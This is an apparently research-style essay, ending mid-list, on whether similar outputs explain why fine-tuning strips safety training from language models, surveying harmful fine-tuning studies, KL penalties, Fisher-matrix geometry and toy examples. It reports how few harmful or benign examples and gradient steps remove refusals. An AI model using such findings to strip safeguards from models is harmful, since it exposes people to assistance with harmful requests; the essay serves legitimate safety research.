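# Does similarity in outputs explain why fine-tuning removes safety training so easily?

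## Two ways to measure how far a model has moved

Large language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The resulting base model will often comply with requests for help with a crime, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse them. Researchers call the result an aligned model, where "aligned" means only that the model refuses such requests. Anyone who can train the aligned model further (fine-tune it) can usually remove the refusals, often with very little training and sometimes without intending to.

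Many safety training methods include a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier model. One explanation of why fine-tuning removes safety training so easily is that if the aligned model still behaves almost like its predecessor, it cannot have moved far, so a small change must be enough to move it back. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so this explanation works only if models with similar outputs also have similar weights.

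### Weights and outputs

A language model with weights θ, typically billions of numbers, gives a probability π_θ(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. In other words, a model is a map from settings of the weights to output distributions, and one can measure distance on either side of the map. Weight distance is usually the Euclidean norm ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. Output distance compares the probabilities that two models give to responses on some stated set of prompts, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

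KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The sum runs over all responses y. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of the response's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and otherwise refuses, and that after safety training it refuses 99% of the time. If we treat compliance and refusal as the only two responses, KL(aligned‖base) is about 2.2 nats, while KL(base‖aligned) is about 3.8.

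Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that the divergence between two models over a whole response equals the expected sum of their divergences at each token position, so one can find where in a response the models differ.

### What the penalty does

The best-known home of the KL penalty is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, fitted to human judgements about which of two responses is better, scores the language model's responses, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. Pursuing reward alone ends badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum would be a degenerate model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference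 Optimization*, add that the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a KL term and maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, whose weights stay fixed, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The optimum has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

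The reference model's probability for each response is multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities again add up to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same objective but learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model.

In this formula, Z(x) cancels for any two responses to the same prompt, so training shifts the log-odds between them by their difference in reward divided by β. Responses with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities, but a difference in reward can change them a great deal. In the example above, the odds of refusal go from 1:9 to 99:1, a factor of 891, which takes a reward gap of only about 6.8β. The penalty discourages changes that do not increase reward, but it still allows a large change on harmful prompts. This is why an aligned model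 can have a small average output distance from its reference and still refuse nearly everything it should.

The KL penalty keeps the aligned model close to a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use a reference that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the reference as often being such a model. The supervised stage between the base model and this reference usually has no KL term, so the penalty limits only how far the model moves after supervised fine-tuning.

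The KL penalty is also less standard than it was. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists recent recipes that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. These recipes are for reasoning and tool use, so they are weak evidence about how developers train refusal. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions with low KL even when β is zero, so omitting the penalty does not necessarily lead to a large output distance.

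### How little training it takes

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's safety behaviour, whether or not the person training the model intends it. Most later work builds on a demonstration by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave each model 330 prohibited instructions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

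| Data for further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama-2 took five gradient steps (updates of the weights). The developers had used thousands or millions of data points for safety tuning. Qi and colleagues (2023) inferred from this difference that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". They may well be right, but their experiment measured only how easily safety training can be removed. Anyone who wants to explain this by how little safety training changes the model needs to measure the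 size of that change separately.

The models in that study are now old, but later studies have found the same effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a newer kind of safety training, guided by probes that read a model's internal activations. Fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed the safety that this training had instilled, even when all the conversations were benign. When at least a fifth of them were harmful, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on StrongREJECT, which measures how much a response actually helps with a harmful request. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four safety-aligned models. Some models resisted losing their safety training more than others, and the method that removed it most effectively was not the one that restored it best.

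We can define a model's fragility by how little fine-tuning, in steps, examples or learning rate, brings the suppressed behaviour back. It is better to measure compliance throughout training than only at the end, because two models can both end up fully compliant even if one took ten times as long. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports such a curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which the share of harmful answers rises from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model therefore takes three or four steps to reach a threshold of 50%. This number means little on its own, because one step at a high learning rate can move the weights further than several at a low one. Comparisons of fragility between models therefore need the same data and training settings.

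### Where in a response the two models differ

The same paper contains the most direct evidence that an aligned model and its base model have similar outputs. Qi and colleagues (2024) paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer and computed KL(aligned‖base) at every token position in those answers, using the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

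Refusals also tend to start with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Making the Llama *base* model begin its response with a short apology and refusal reduced its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%, and for the Gemma base model the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one.

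The later tokens of harmful answers stay as they were because nothing in training acts to change them. Qi and colleagues give roughly this explanation. Human writers do not produce examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal halfway through, and in reinforcement learning a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn more from. The KL penalty seems very unlikely to be what keeps the later tokens unchanged, because it is an average over responses that the model itself produces during training. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, responses that open with a harmful answer carry almost no weight in that average, so changing how the model continues them would hardly affect the penalty.

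Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive the concentration on early tokens from the learning dynamics. After the opening words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with confidence. If it gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is at most proportional to √(2ε), so those positions contribute little to training. The result does not require a KL penalty and covers plain supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO. However, the proof assumes that the later tokens are nearly certain, while their measured probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were only around 0.5. The authors claim support only for a softer version of the assumption.

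Safety training also does not always produce this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the pattern as a known property of current models, but its own method has the model assess a conversation before deciding how to respond, and it reports that this spreads the divergence between its aligned and unaligned models over the assessment. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method that trains a model to reason about safety, produces high divergence from the base model at all token positions on safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts. An aligned model can therefore be far from its base model on harmful requests and close to it on everything else, a difference that would be hidden if output distance were averaged over all prompts.

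### The argument from closeness

Spelled out in full, the view that a KL penalty explains the ease of harmful fine-tuning, the KL account for short, has three steps:

1. The penalty keeps the aligned model's outputs close to those of the base model.
2. Because the outputs are close, an unaligned solution lies nearby in weight space.
3. What lies nearby in weight space is easy for fine-tuning to reach.

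An unaligned solution is any setting of the weights at which the model is capable and complies with harmful requests. The definition includes capability because a network with scrambled weights also fails to refuse them, but is useless.

Korbak and colleagues write that the KL term constrains the fine-tuned model to stay close to its original distribution, and Rafailov and colleagues describe β as controlling the deviation from the reference. The claim that the penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the reference is sound, subject to the caveats above about what the reference is and where the penalty applies.

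*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating outright that keeping a model's outputs similar also keeps its weights similar, though it studied toxic language in the small model GPT2-medium, not refusal. Training with DPO lowered a toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely moved the weights, with cosine similarity between the parameters before and after training above 0.99 throughout. The components that promote toxic words were still there, and the model had learned to avoid activating them. Rescaling just seven vectors in the network brought the score back up to 0.458. Lee and colleagues hypothesise that the weights moved so little because of the KL term, which "discourages each weight from shifting too drastically".

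This hypothesis concerns the KL penalty and the weights, and it does not address whether similar outputs in general imply similar weights. The evidence for it is also thin. The paper contrasts its result with another group's experiments, in which fine-tuning without a KL penalty made localised changes in late layers, but those experiments used synthetic tasks, so the missing penalty was not the only difference. DPO also starts from the original model's weights, and this run converged after roughly 6,000 pairs of examples. A run that short might well end near the original weights under many other losses.

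Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a hard limit on KL from the aligned model during later fine-tuning restricts training to a neighbourhood in weight space. But they also observe that most directions in weight space have almost no effect on outputs, according to the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the output distribution. The weights could in principle move far along these directions with almost no increase in KL. A small output distance would then not guarantee a small weight distance, and inferring the second from the first needs a further premise, perhaps about how training actually moves the weights.

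Most writers leave this step implicit. Qi and colleagues (2024), for instance, note that output differences are concentrated in the first few tokens and use this directly to explain why so few gradient steps undo them. They argue that the loss on harmful examples has its largest gradients at those tokens, so the outputs there change fast. This is a good argument about outputs and gradients, but it doesn't involve weight distance.

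*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) gives a picture that fits the claim that nearby solutions are easy to reach. The aligned weights sit in a "safety basin", a region in which the model stays safe under random changes to its weights. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, each pass over the data moved the weights further from the aligned model, until they left the basin. But the harmlessness of random changes inside the basin suggests that the direction of movement matters as well as the distance. Fine-tuning may reach a distant unaligned solution sooner than a nearby one if the gradient points towards the distant one.

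### Going back, or going somewhere else

The phrase "undoing safety training" runs together two possible targets. One is the base model's own weights. The other is any unaligned solution whatever, of which the base model is only one. If U stands for the set of all unaligned solutions, and the base model belongs to it, then

distance(θ_aligned, U) ≤ ‖θ_aligned − θ_base‖

If the base model is near the aligned model in weight space, there is therefore an unaligned solution nearby. But some other unaligned solution could be very close even if the base model is far away. So evidence that the aligned model has moved a long way from the base model would not show that it is safe from fine-tuning, and the ease of removing safety training by fine-tuning does not show that the base model is near.

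The limited evidence on the route suggests that harmful fine-tuning does not reverse the weight change made by alignment. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the direction from Llama-2-7B's unaligned weights to its aligned weights with the direction of the weight change under harmful fine-tuning. If the model were retracing its path, the cosine similarity between the two would be near −1. The measured average was 0.00063, which is almost exactly perpendicular, and it hardly varied between 10 and 500 training examples. Random directions gave a higher value, 0.0085, from which *AsFT* concludes that the harmful direction is *especially* orthogonal to the alignment direction. This seems an over-reading, as both numbers are practically zero and unrelated directions in a space of very many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Still, these models lost their safety without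 moving toward the base model's weights.

A model can still return to its earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) reports that models under further fine-tuning tend to revert to the distribution they formed in pretraining, which it calls elasticity. It explains this by the size of the datasets, not by a KL penalty. In its theory, a disturbance changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Pretraining uses vastly more data than alignment, so the fit to the alignment data worsens most. The theorem assumes that the model is trained on all the data jointly, but in practice the stages come one after another, and it is not obvious how much of the result still holds. The paper counts a model as having reverted when its behaviour comes within a small distance of the original model's, so a model can revert even if its weights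 are quite unlike those it started from.

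## The case for inferring a nearby unaligned model from similar outputs

Inferring a nearby unaligned solution from similar outputs requires an equation that relates changes in the weights to changes in the outputs. Such an equation exists for small changes, but it only lets us infer similar outputs from nearby weights, not the reverse. A better argument does show that a nearby solution exists, but it requires an assumption about the network that doesn't follow from a small KL divergence.

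### How KL depends on a small change of weights

Let δ be a small change to the weights θ. To second order, the log-probability of a response becomes

log π_{θ+δ}(y|x) ≈ log π_θ(y|x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Subtracting the right-hand side from log π_θ(y|x) and averaging over responses drawn from π_θ gives KL(π_θ‖π_{θ+δ}). The average of g is zero, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so the first-order term vanishes. The average of −H equals the Fisher matrix, F = E[ggᵀ], which leaves

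KL(π_θ‖π_{θ+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the same formula for the divergence taken in the opposite order, so the order of the distributions doesn't matter for very small changes. The Fisher matrix F is an average over prompts, so it depends on which set of prompts is used.

The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue measures how steeply KL rises along its direction. No eigenvalue is negative. Writing λ_min and λ_max for the smallest and largest, we get

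½ λ_min ‖δ‖² ≤ KL ≤ ½ λ_max ‖δ‖²

Under the upper bound, a small weight change produces a small KL unless λ_max is enormous. The KL account depends on the lower bound, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ ≤ √(2·KL/λ_min). If λ_min is zero, this puts no limit on the weight distance. Suppose a network has one direction with eigenvalue 100 and another with 0.000001. A KL of 0.01 nats then allows the weights to move 0.014 along the first and, if the approximation still holds that far out, 141 along the second.

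### Most directions are nearly flat

Large networks do have eigenvalues this uneven. Karakida, Akaho and Amari showed in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that in very wide networks with random weights, most eigenvalues are close to zero while the largest is huge. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), they extended this to networks that output probabilities, where the number of very large eigenvalues matches the number of output classes.

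Those theorems cover simple networks before training, but we can reach a similar conclusion for language models by counting. Each token position adds at most as many independent directions to F as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Take a model with seven billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000, and measure output distance on 100 responses of 100 tokens each. F then has at most 320 million non-zero eigenvalues, so the outputs on those responses do not change, to this order, along at least 95% of the independent directions. More prompts would raise the limit, but some flat directions remain however many prompts we add. For example, if the output depends on two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other does not change it.

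Two groups have estimated the Fisher matrix for refusal in language models. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe completions and found that the eigenvalues fall off steeply in every layer they examined. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared 100 safety prompts with 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for science. Guo and colleagues took one gradient per example, so each matrix could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the model. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the remaining directions are flat, but this limit doesn't affect the comparison between safety and science, because both used the same number of examples.

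Guo and colleagues also found that safety training lowered the top eigenvalues for refusal roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Under the quadratic formula, the same KL would then allow a weight change about ten times larger at the aligned model than at the model before safety training. Part of the drop is probably automatic, because they measured gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which shrink towards zero as that probability approaches one. Even so, the drop makes it harder to infer weight distance from output distance, because the relationship between the two changes during safety training.

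The quadratic formula also holds only near the starting weights. Springer and colleagues prove that fine-tuning which starts along flat directions can bend into steep ones, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Under their conditions, movement into the steep directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time. KL grows with the square of that movement, so early in training the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. One condition is that the gradient changes direction strongly enough, which they did not measure in a real model because it would take too much compute.

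### A better argument, from the Jacobian

Two models with similar outputs need not have similar weights. But the KL account requires only that some unaligned model have weights close to the aligned model's, and redundancy in the weights doesn't rule that out.

Let z be the logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities, collected over all the prompts and token positions of interest. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the weights. To first order, a weight change δ alters the logits by Jδ. Suppose that Δz is the change in logits that would make the aligned model comply. If the network can produce this change, it usually can in very many ways, and the one with the smallest norm is

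δ = J⁺Δz

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. Splitting Δz into components cᵢ along the singular directions of J, whose singular values are σᵢ, gives the length of this change:

‖δ‖² = Σ cᵢ²/σᵢ²

The flat directions that undermined the lower bound on KL don't contribute to this sum, because the smallest solution excludes movement that adds length without changing the logits. The size of that solution depends on whether Δz lies along output directions in which J has large singular values. If it does, J is well conditioned for this change, and similar outputs do imply a nearby solution. For example, if Δz has length 7.5 and lies along a direction with singular value 100, a weight change of length 0.075 is enough. If the singular value is 0.1, the shortest change has length 75. The same two sets of logits could occur in either case.

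Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, make the argument exact for networks trained with a squared-error loss. Let the misfit be the distance between the network's present outputs and the target outputs. They assume that all singular values of J lie between α and β throughout a ball of radius 4 × misfit/α around the starting weights, and that J does not change too much inside it. They then prove that

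- every exact solution in the region lies at least misfit/β from the start,
- gradient descent reaches an exact solution within 4 × misfit/α of the start, and
- this solution is at most 4β/α times as far away as the nearest one.

The theorem therefore covers both claims the KL account needs, that a solution is near and that training reaches it. It also shows how strongly the guaranteed number of steps depends on the conditioning ratio β/α. At the largest step size the theorem allows, each step shrinks the squared misfit by a factor of at most 1 − α²/(4β²), so the guaranteed number of steps grows with (β/α)² but only with the logarithm of the initial misfit. If β/α is 10, starting with outputs half as far from the target saves about 550 steps, while halving β/α cuts the total to about a quarter. These are upper bounds on training time, and language models do not use a squared-error loss, but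 the results make it doubtful that closeness of outputs is the main reason fine-tuning is fast.

We can't assume that J is well conditioned in general. Karakida and colleagues point out that JJᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix in the squared-error case, and that the gap between the largest eigenvalue and the average widens with more samples. There is some reason to think the argument holds for refusal. The change needed is mostly confined to the first few tokens, and measurements by Guo and colleagues suggest that a few steep directions control it, which would put an unaligned solution close by. But a low KL between the aligned model and the base model does not establish that these directions are steep, because steepness depends on how the network's outputs respond to its weights.

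Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula in which the two ingredients appear separately. The change in the probability of a safe response is proportional to

p(1 − p) · (q_safe − q_unsafe)ᵀ Δz

where p is the present probability of a safe response, and q_safe and q_unsafe are the next-token distributions given that the response will turn out safe or unsafe. All of these depend on outputs alone. But Δz, the change in logits caused by a training step, depends on how the gradients for different prompts and tokens overlap, which is to say on JJᵀ. Two models could agree on every probability in the formula and still respond at different speeds to the same training example.

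### A small average can hide a large difference

The Jacobian argument requires the outputs to be close on harmful prompts, because the relevant Δz is the change needed on those prompts. The KL penalty, however, is an average over whatever prompts the developer trains on.

Suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful, that the base model refuses 5% of these and the aligned model 99%, and that the two models behave identically on everything else. With refusal and compliance as the only two responses, the divergence on a harmful prompt is

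KL(aligned‖base) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.05) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.91 nats

Averaged over all prompts it is only about 0.029 nats, so the average all but hides the change.

The figure of 1% is plausible. *Watch the Weights* (2025) sampled 3,000 examples from the training data of OLMo, an open language model, and used another model to classify them. Refusals made up 1.13% of the supervised fine-tuning data and 0.47% of the preference data used for DPO. The KL term applies during DPO, and at the DPO rate the average in the example would be 0.014 nats.

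On the harmful prompts, the odds of refusal go from 1:19 to 99:1, a change of 7.5 in the logit. This change is too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. For a choice between two responses, the Fisher information about the logit is p(1 − p), or 0.0099 at the aligned model, so the formula predicts a KL of ½ × 0.0099 × 7.5², about 0.28 nats. The true value is ten times larger. Harmful fine-tuning need not reverse the whole change, but even lowering the refusal rate from 99% to 50% requires a logit change of 4.6.

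A formal version of the KL account runs into the same difficulty. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) bounds the KL between the aligned and pretraining distributions, assuming that training maximises a bounded alignment term with a KL penalty. A simple bound of this kind follows from the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, in which the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response cannot exceed (r_max − r_min)/β. In the example, refusing must earn 7.5β more reward than complying, so the bound allows 7.5 nats. That hardly counts as close, and the bound does not constrain the weights.

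Limits on KL divergence in later fine-tuning are often even looser. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models of several sizes for safety and then fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the model they started from, and the safety reward fell as the divergence grew. Over a 100-token response, that limit comes to 30 nats, ten times the divergence between the aligned and base models on harmful prompts in the example. Plenty of unaligned models would fall within a region of that size.

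The two models can also differ on benign prompts, though for *SAVeR²* they differ almost only on harmful ones. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct diverged from its base model by 23.4 on benign prompts and 18.9 on adversarial ones. This is not surprising, because instruction tuning changes how a model answers nearly everything. But if we take the base model as the reference, the first step of the KL account fails for such a model, because its outputs are far from the base model's on both kinds of prompt.

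### Elasticity and the size of datasets

The elasticity theorem of Ji and colleagues, on why models revert to their pretrained behaviour, concerns three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for alignment and D₃ for later fine-tuning. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is much larger than 1, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is much smaller than 1. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Compression here amounts to prediction, because a model that gives a text a higher probability can encode it in fewer bits. The theorem states that

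dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

so that, up to a constant factor, the fit to the alignment data changes k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. If pretraining used 10,000 times more data than alignment, the fit to the alignment data is 10,000 times as sensitive. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

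The proof treats the model's output distribution as an average of the datasets' distributions, weighted by their sizes. It also assumes that

- the model captures the tree of possible texts perfectly down to some depth, which grows with the size of the model,
- the datasets are independent of one another, and
- the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution (a heavy-tailed curve) with the same parameters.

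Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main theoretical limitation. A more important limitation for this question is that the derivation does not use the models' weights, and the theorem uses KL only to measure fit. Any two models with the same outputs have the same γ₁ and γ₂, so we cannot use the theorem to infer how far apart their weights are or how many steps separate them.

The paper also seems to have a sign error. It defines its normalised compression rate as log M − γ, where γ is the length of the code relative to the text and M is a constant, and proves that this rate rises for both datasets. A higher rate means a shorter code and so a better fit, but the paper interprets it as a worse fit. As printed, the result implies that a little extra fine-tuning data slightly improves the fit to the alignment data. The claim that alignment is what weakens therefore has to rest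 on the experiments.

The first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier checkpoint than forwards to a later one. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets and saved three checkpoints each time. They then trained later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones. Training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons. The margins varied widely, from 0.2268 against 0.3229 to 0.1719 against 0.1721, and for the two Llama2 models on safety data they never exceeded 0.015. The two directions also use different target texts, so the comparison is not quite fair. If the earlier checkpoint writes more predictable responses, the loss on them will be lower even if going backwards is no easier.

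The second experiment measured how fast a trained behaviour disappears. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, or of positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the opposite training began, then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). These trends are good evidence that pretraining affects how quickly a behaviour returns. They fit the spring analogy less well, because more alignment data should make the alignment spring stiffer. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had been pulled further from the pretraining distribution, so they had further to return.

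Huang and colleagues found a similarly rapid reversal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but attribute it to how narrow the trained behaviour is. They trained models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary varied refusals, or refusals in ten styles. At the same safety rate, the models with narrower training lost their safety faster, even when later fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless instructions. Dataset size can't easily explain this, because the prompts were the same in all four conditions.

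They also showed that a model returned to its earlier behaviour keeps traces of the training that was reversed. After training Gemma-2-2B on safe responses, they reversed the training until its safety rate matched that of the starting model. The model still gave the safe responses a higher probability than the starting model did. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 at the start, −1.152 after a reversal that followed 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 after one that followed 1,024 steps. Models that had received more safety training also relearned safety faster. A matching safety rate is thus a poor guide to how a model will respond to further training. However, the traces appear in the output probabilities, so this experiment does not show whether models with fully identical outputs would also differ.

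### Nearness through training history

The simplest reason to expect an unaligned solution nearby requires no theory of outputs. Developers make the aligned model by starting from the base model and training it for a limited time. The distance between the two cannot exceed the length of the path that training took:

‖θ_aligned − θ_base‖ ≤ the sum of the lengths of all the steps

Suppose safety training runs for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with Adam, a common optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. No weight then moves by much more than 0.001. If a typical weight has a magnitude of 0.02, this is a change of at most about 5%. The base model is unaligned, so there is an unaligned model at least this close to the safety-trained one. A KL penalty may reduce the movement further by opposing some of the updates, but this limit holds without one.

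Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result also supports this. In their setting, gradient descent stops at a solution nearly as close to its starting point as any other, because there is almost no gradient along the flat directions to move the weights. Trained models can therefore have similar weights as well as similar outputs, even though similar outputs don't require similar weights. The KL account may seem so natural because inferring similar weights from similar outputs often gives the right answer in ordinary safety training, though the reason is where training began.

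The model's training history also explains why the nearby unaligned model is capable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes harmful responses less likely but leaves intact the ability to produce them, which the model acquired in pretraining. Experiments by Guo and colleagues support a similar view. Fine-tuning on just 100 benign examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance now grew larger. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the success rate by 50% without changing the weights. Evidently, both behaviours were present before fine-tuning, which changed their relative strength.

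The experiments on reversal also favour this explanation. Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both instilled the first behaviour by plain supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL penalty, and it still disappeared quickly, so the penalty isn't necessary for fragility. A defender of the KL account could reply that such short training leaves the outputs close anyway, and that fragility depends on this closeness, whatever produced it.

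The explanation from training history is also incomplete, because a short distance to the unaligned model guarantees an easy return only if the gradient leads there. But it differs from the KL account in what it predicts for a network that starts from random weights and learns to copy the aligned model's outputs. This copy was never both unaligned and capable. If similar outputs make safety training easy to remove, fine-tuning should undo the copy's safe behavior as easily as the original's, whereas if history is responsible, the copy's should be harder to undo.

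## Models with identical outputs that respond differently to fine-tuning

Two models can have different weights but identical outputs, because some changes to the weights leave every output the same. Such models can still lose their safety training at different speeds, as even an example with two weights can show. Output distance alone therefore doesn't determine how fast fine-tuning removes safety training.

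### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its log-odds of refusing a harmful request are z = ab. The settings (2, 2) and (40, 0.1) both give z = 4, a refusal probability of about 0.98. The KL divergence between their output distributions is therefore zero, and both are equally far from the output distribution of any base model.

The model refuses only half the time once z = 0, which happens when either weight is zero. The nearest such point in weight space is 2 away from the model at (2, 2) but only 0.1 away from the model at (40, 0.1).

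Fine-tuning also changes z at different speeds in the two settings. The gradient of z is (b, a), so a small gradient step moves z in proportion to a² + b², which is 8 at the first setting and about 1,600 at the second. Suppose we train the model to comply, using the negative log-probability of compliance as the loss. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step lowers z from 4 to 3.99 at (2, 2) and from 4 to 2.43 at (40, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers z to 3.25 at the first setting and overshoots to −153 at the second. In a real network, where the same weights affect many outputs, an overshoot of that size would probably ruin the model. So the second setting is much easier to fine-tune at a low learning rate, but may be impossible to fine-tune at a high one.

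In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) exactly solved a slightly larger version of this model, where b is a vector of weights. Their result implies that, with two weights, δ = a² − b² stays constant during training if the steps are very small and both weights have the same learning rate. The speed factor a² + b² equals √(δ² + 4z²), and we can work out z from the model's outputs, but not δ.

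Weight distance also has a weakness, because it depends on how we parameterize the model. If we measure a in units 20 times larger and b in units 20 times smaller, (40, 0.1) becomes (2, 2). The nearest point with z = 0 is then 2 away, and gradient descent in the new units behaves as it did at (2, 2). A claim about weight distance therefore only makes sense in the coordinates used to train the model.

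The size of the gap also depends on the optimiser. With Adam at a learning rate of η, the first step changes z by about 4η at (2, 2) and 40η at (40, 0.1), because both weights move about equally far. The gap between the settings shrinks from a factor of 200 to 10. Adam's speed is limited by the largest change that any single weight needs, which can be very different from the Euclidean distance. In a model with seven billion weights, changing every weight by 0.0001 covers a Euclidean distance of about 8.4. Adam can do this as quickly as it can change one weight by 0.0001, but moving a single weight by 8.4 would take about 84,000 times as long.

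The choice of coordinates also matters in practice for language models. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on another task while freezing the weights that mattered most for safety. Under four kinds of attack, the model scored 53.84 with nothing frozen, 33.95 with 10% of the weights frozen and 18.43 with half of them frozen, where lower is safer. They then rotated the coordinates of the weight matrices to line up with the model's activations on safety examples. Freezing 10% of the new coordinates gave 14.67, better than freezing half of the old ones. A rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so the improvement came from blocking different directions of movement. This suggests that refusal depends heavily on which directions the weights can move in, as well as how far.

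### Changes that preserve the function

The move from (2, 2) to (40, 0.1) is a function-preserving change, one that alters the weights but leaves every output the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list several for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero:

- swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections
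- multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
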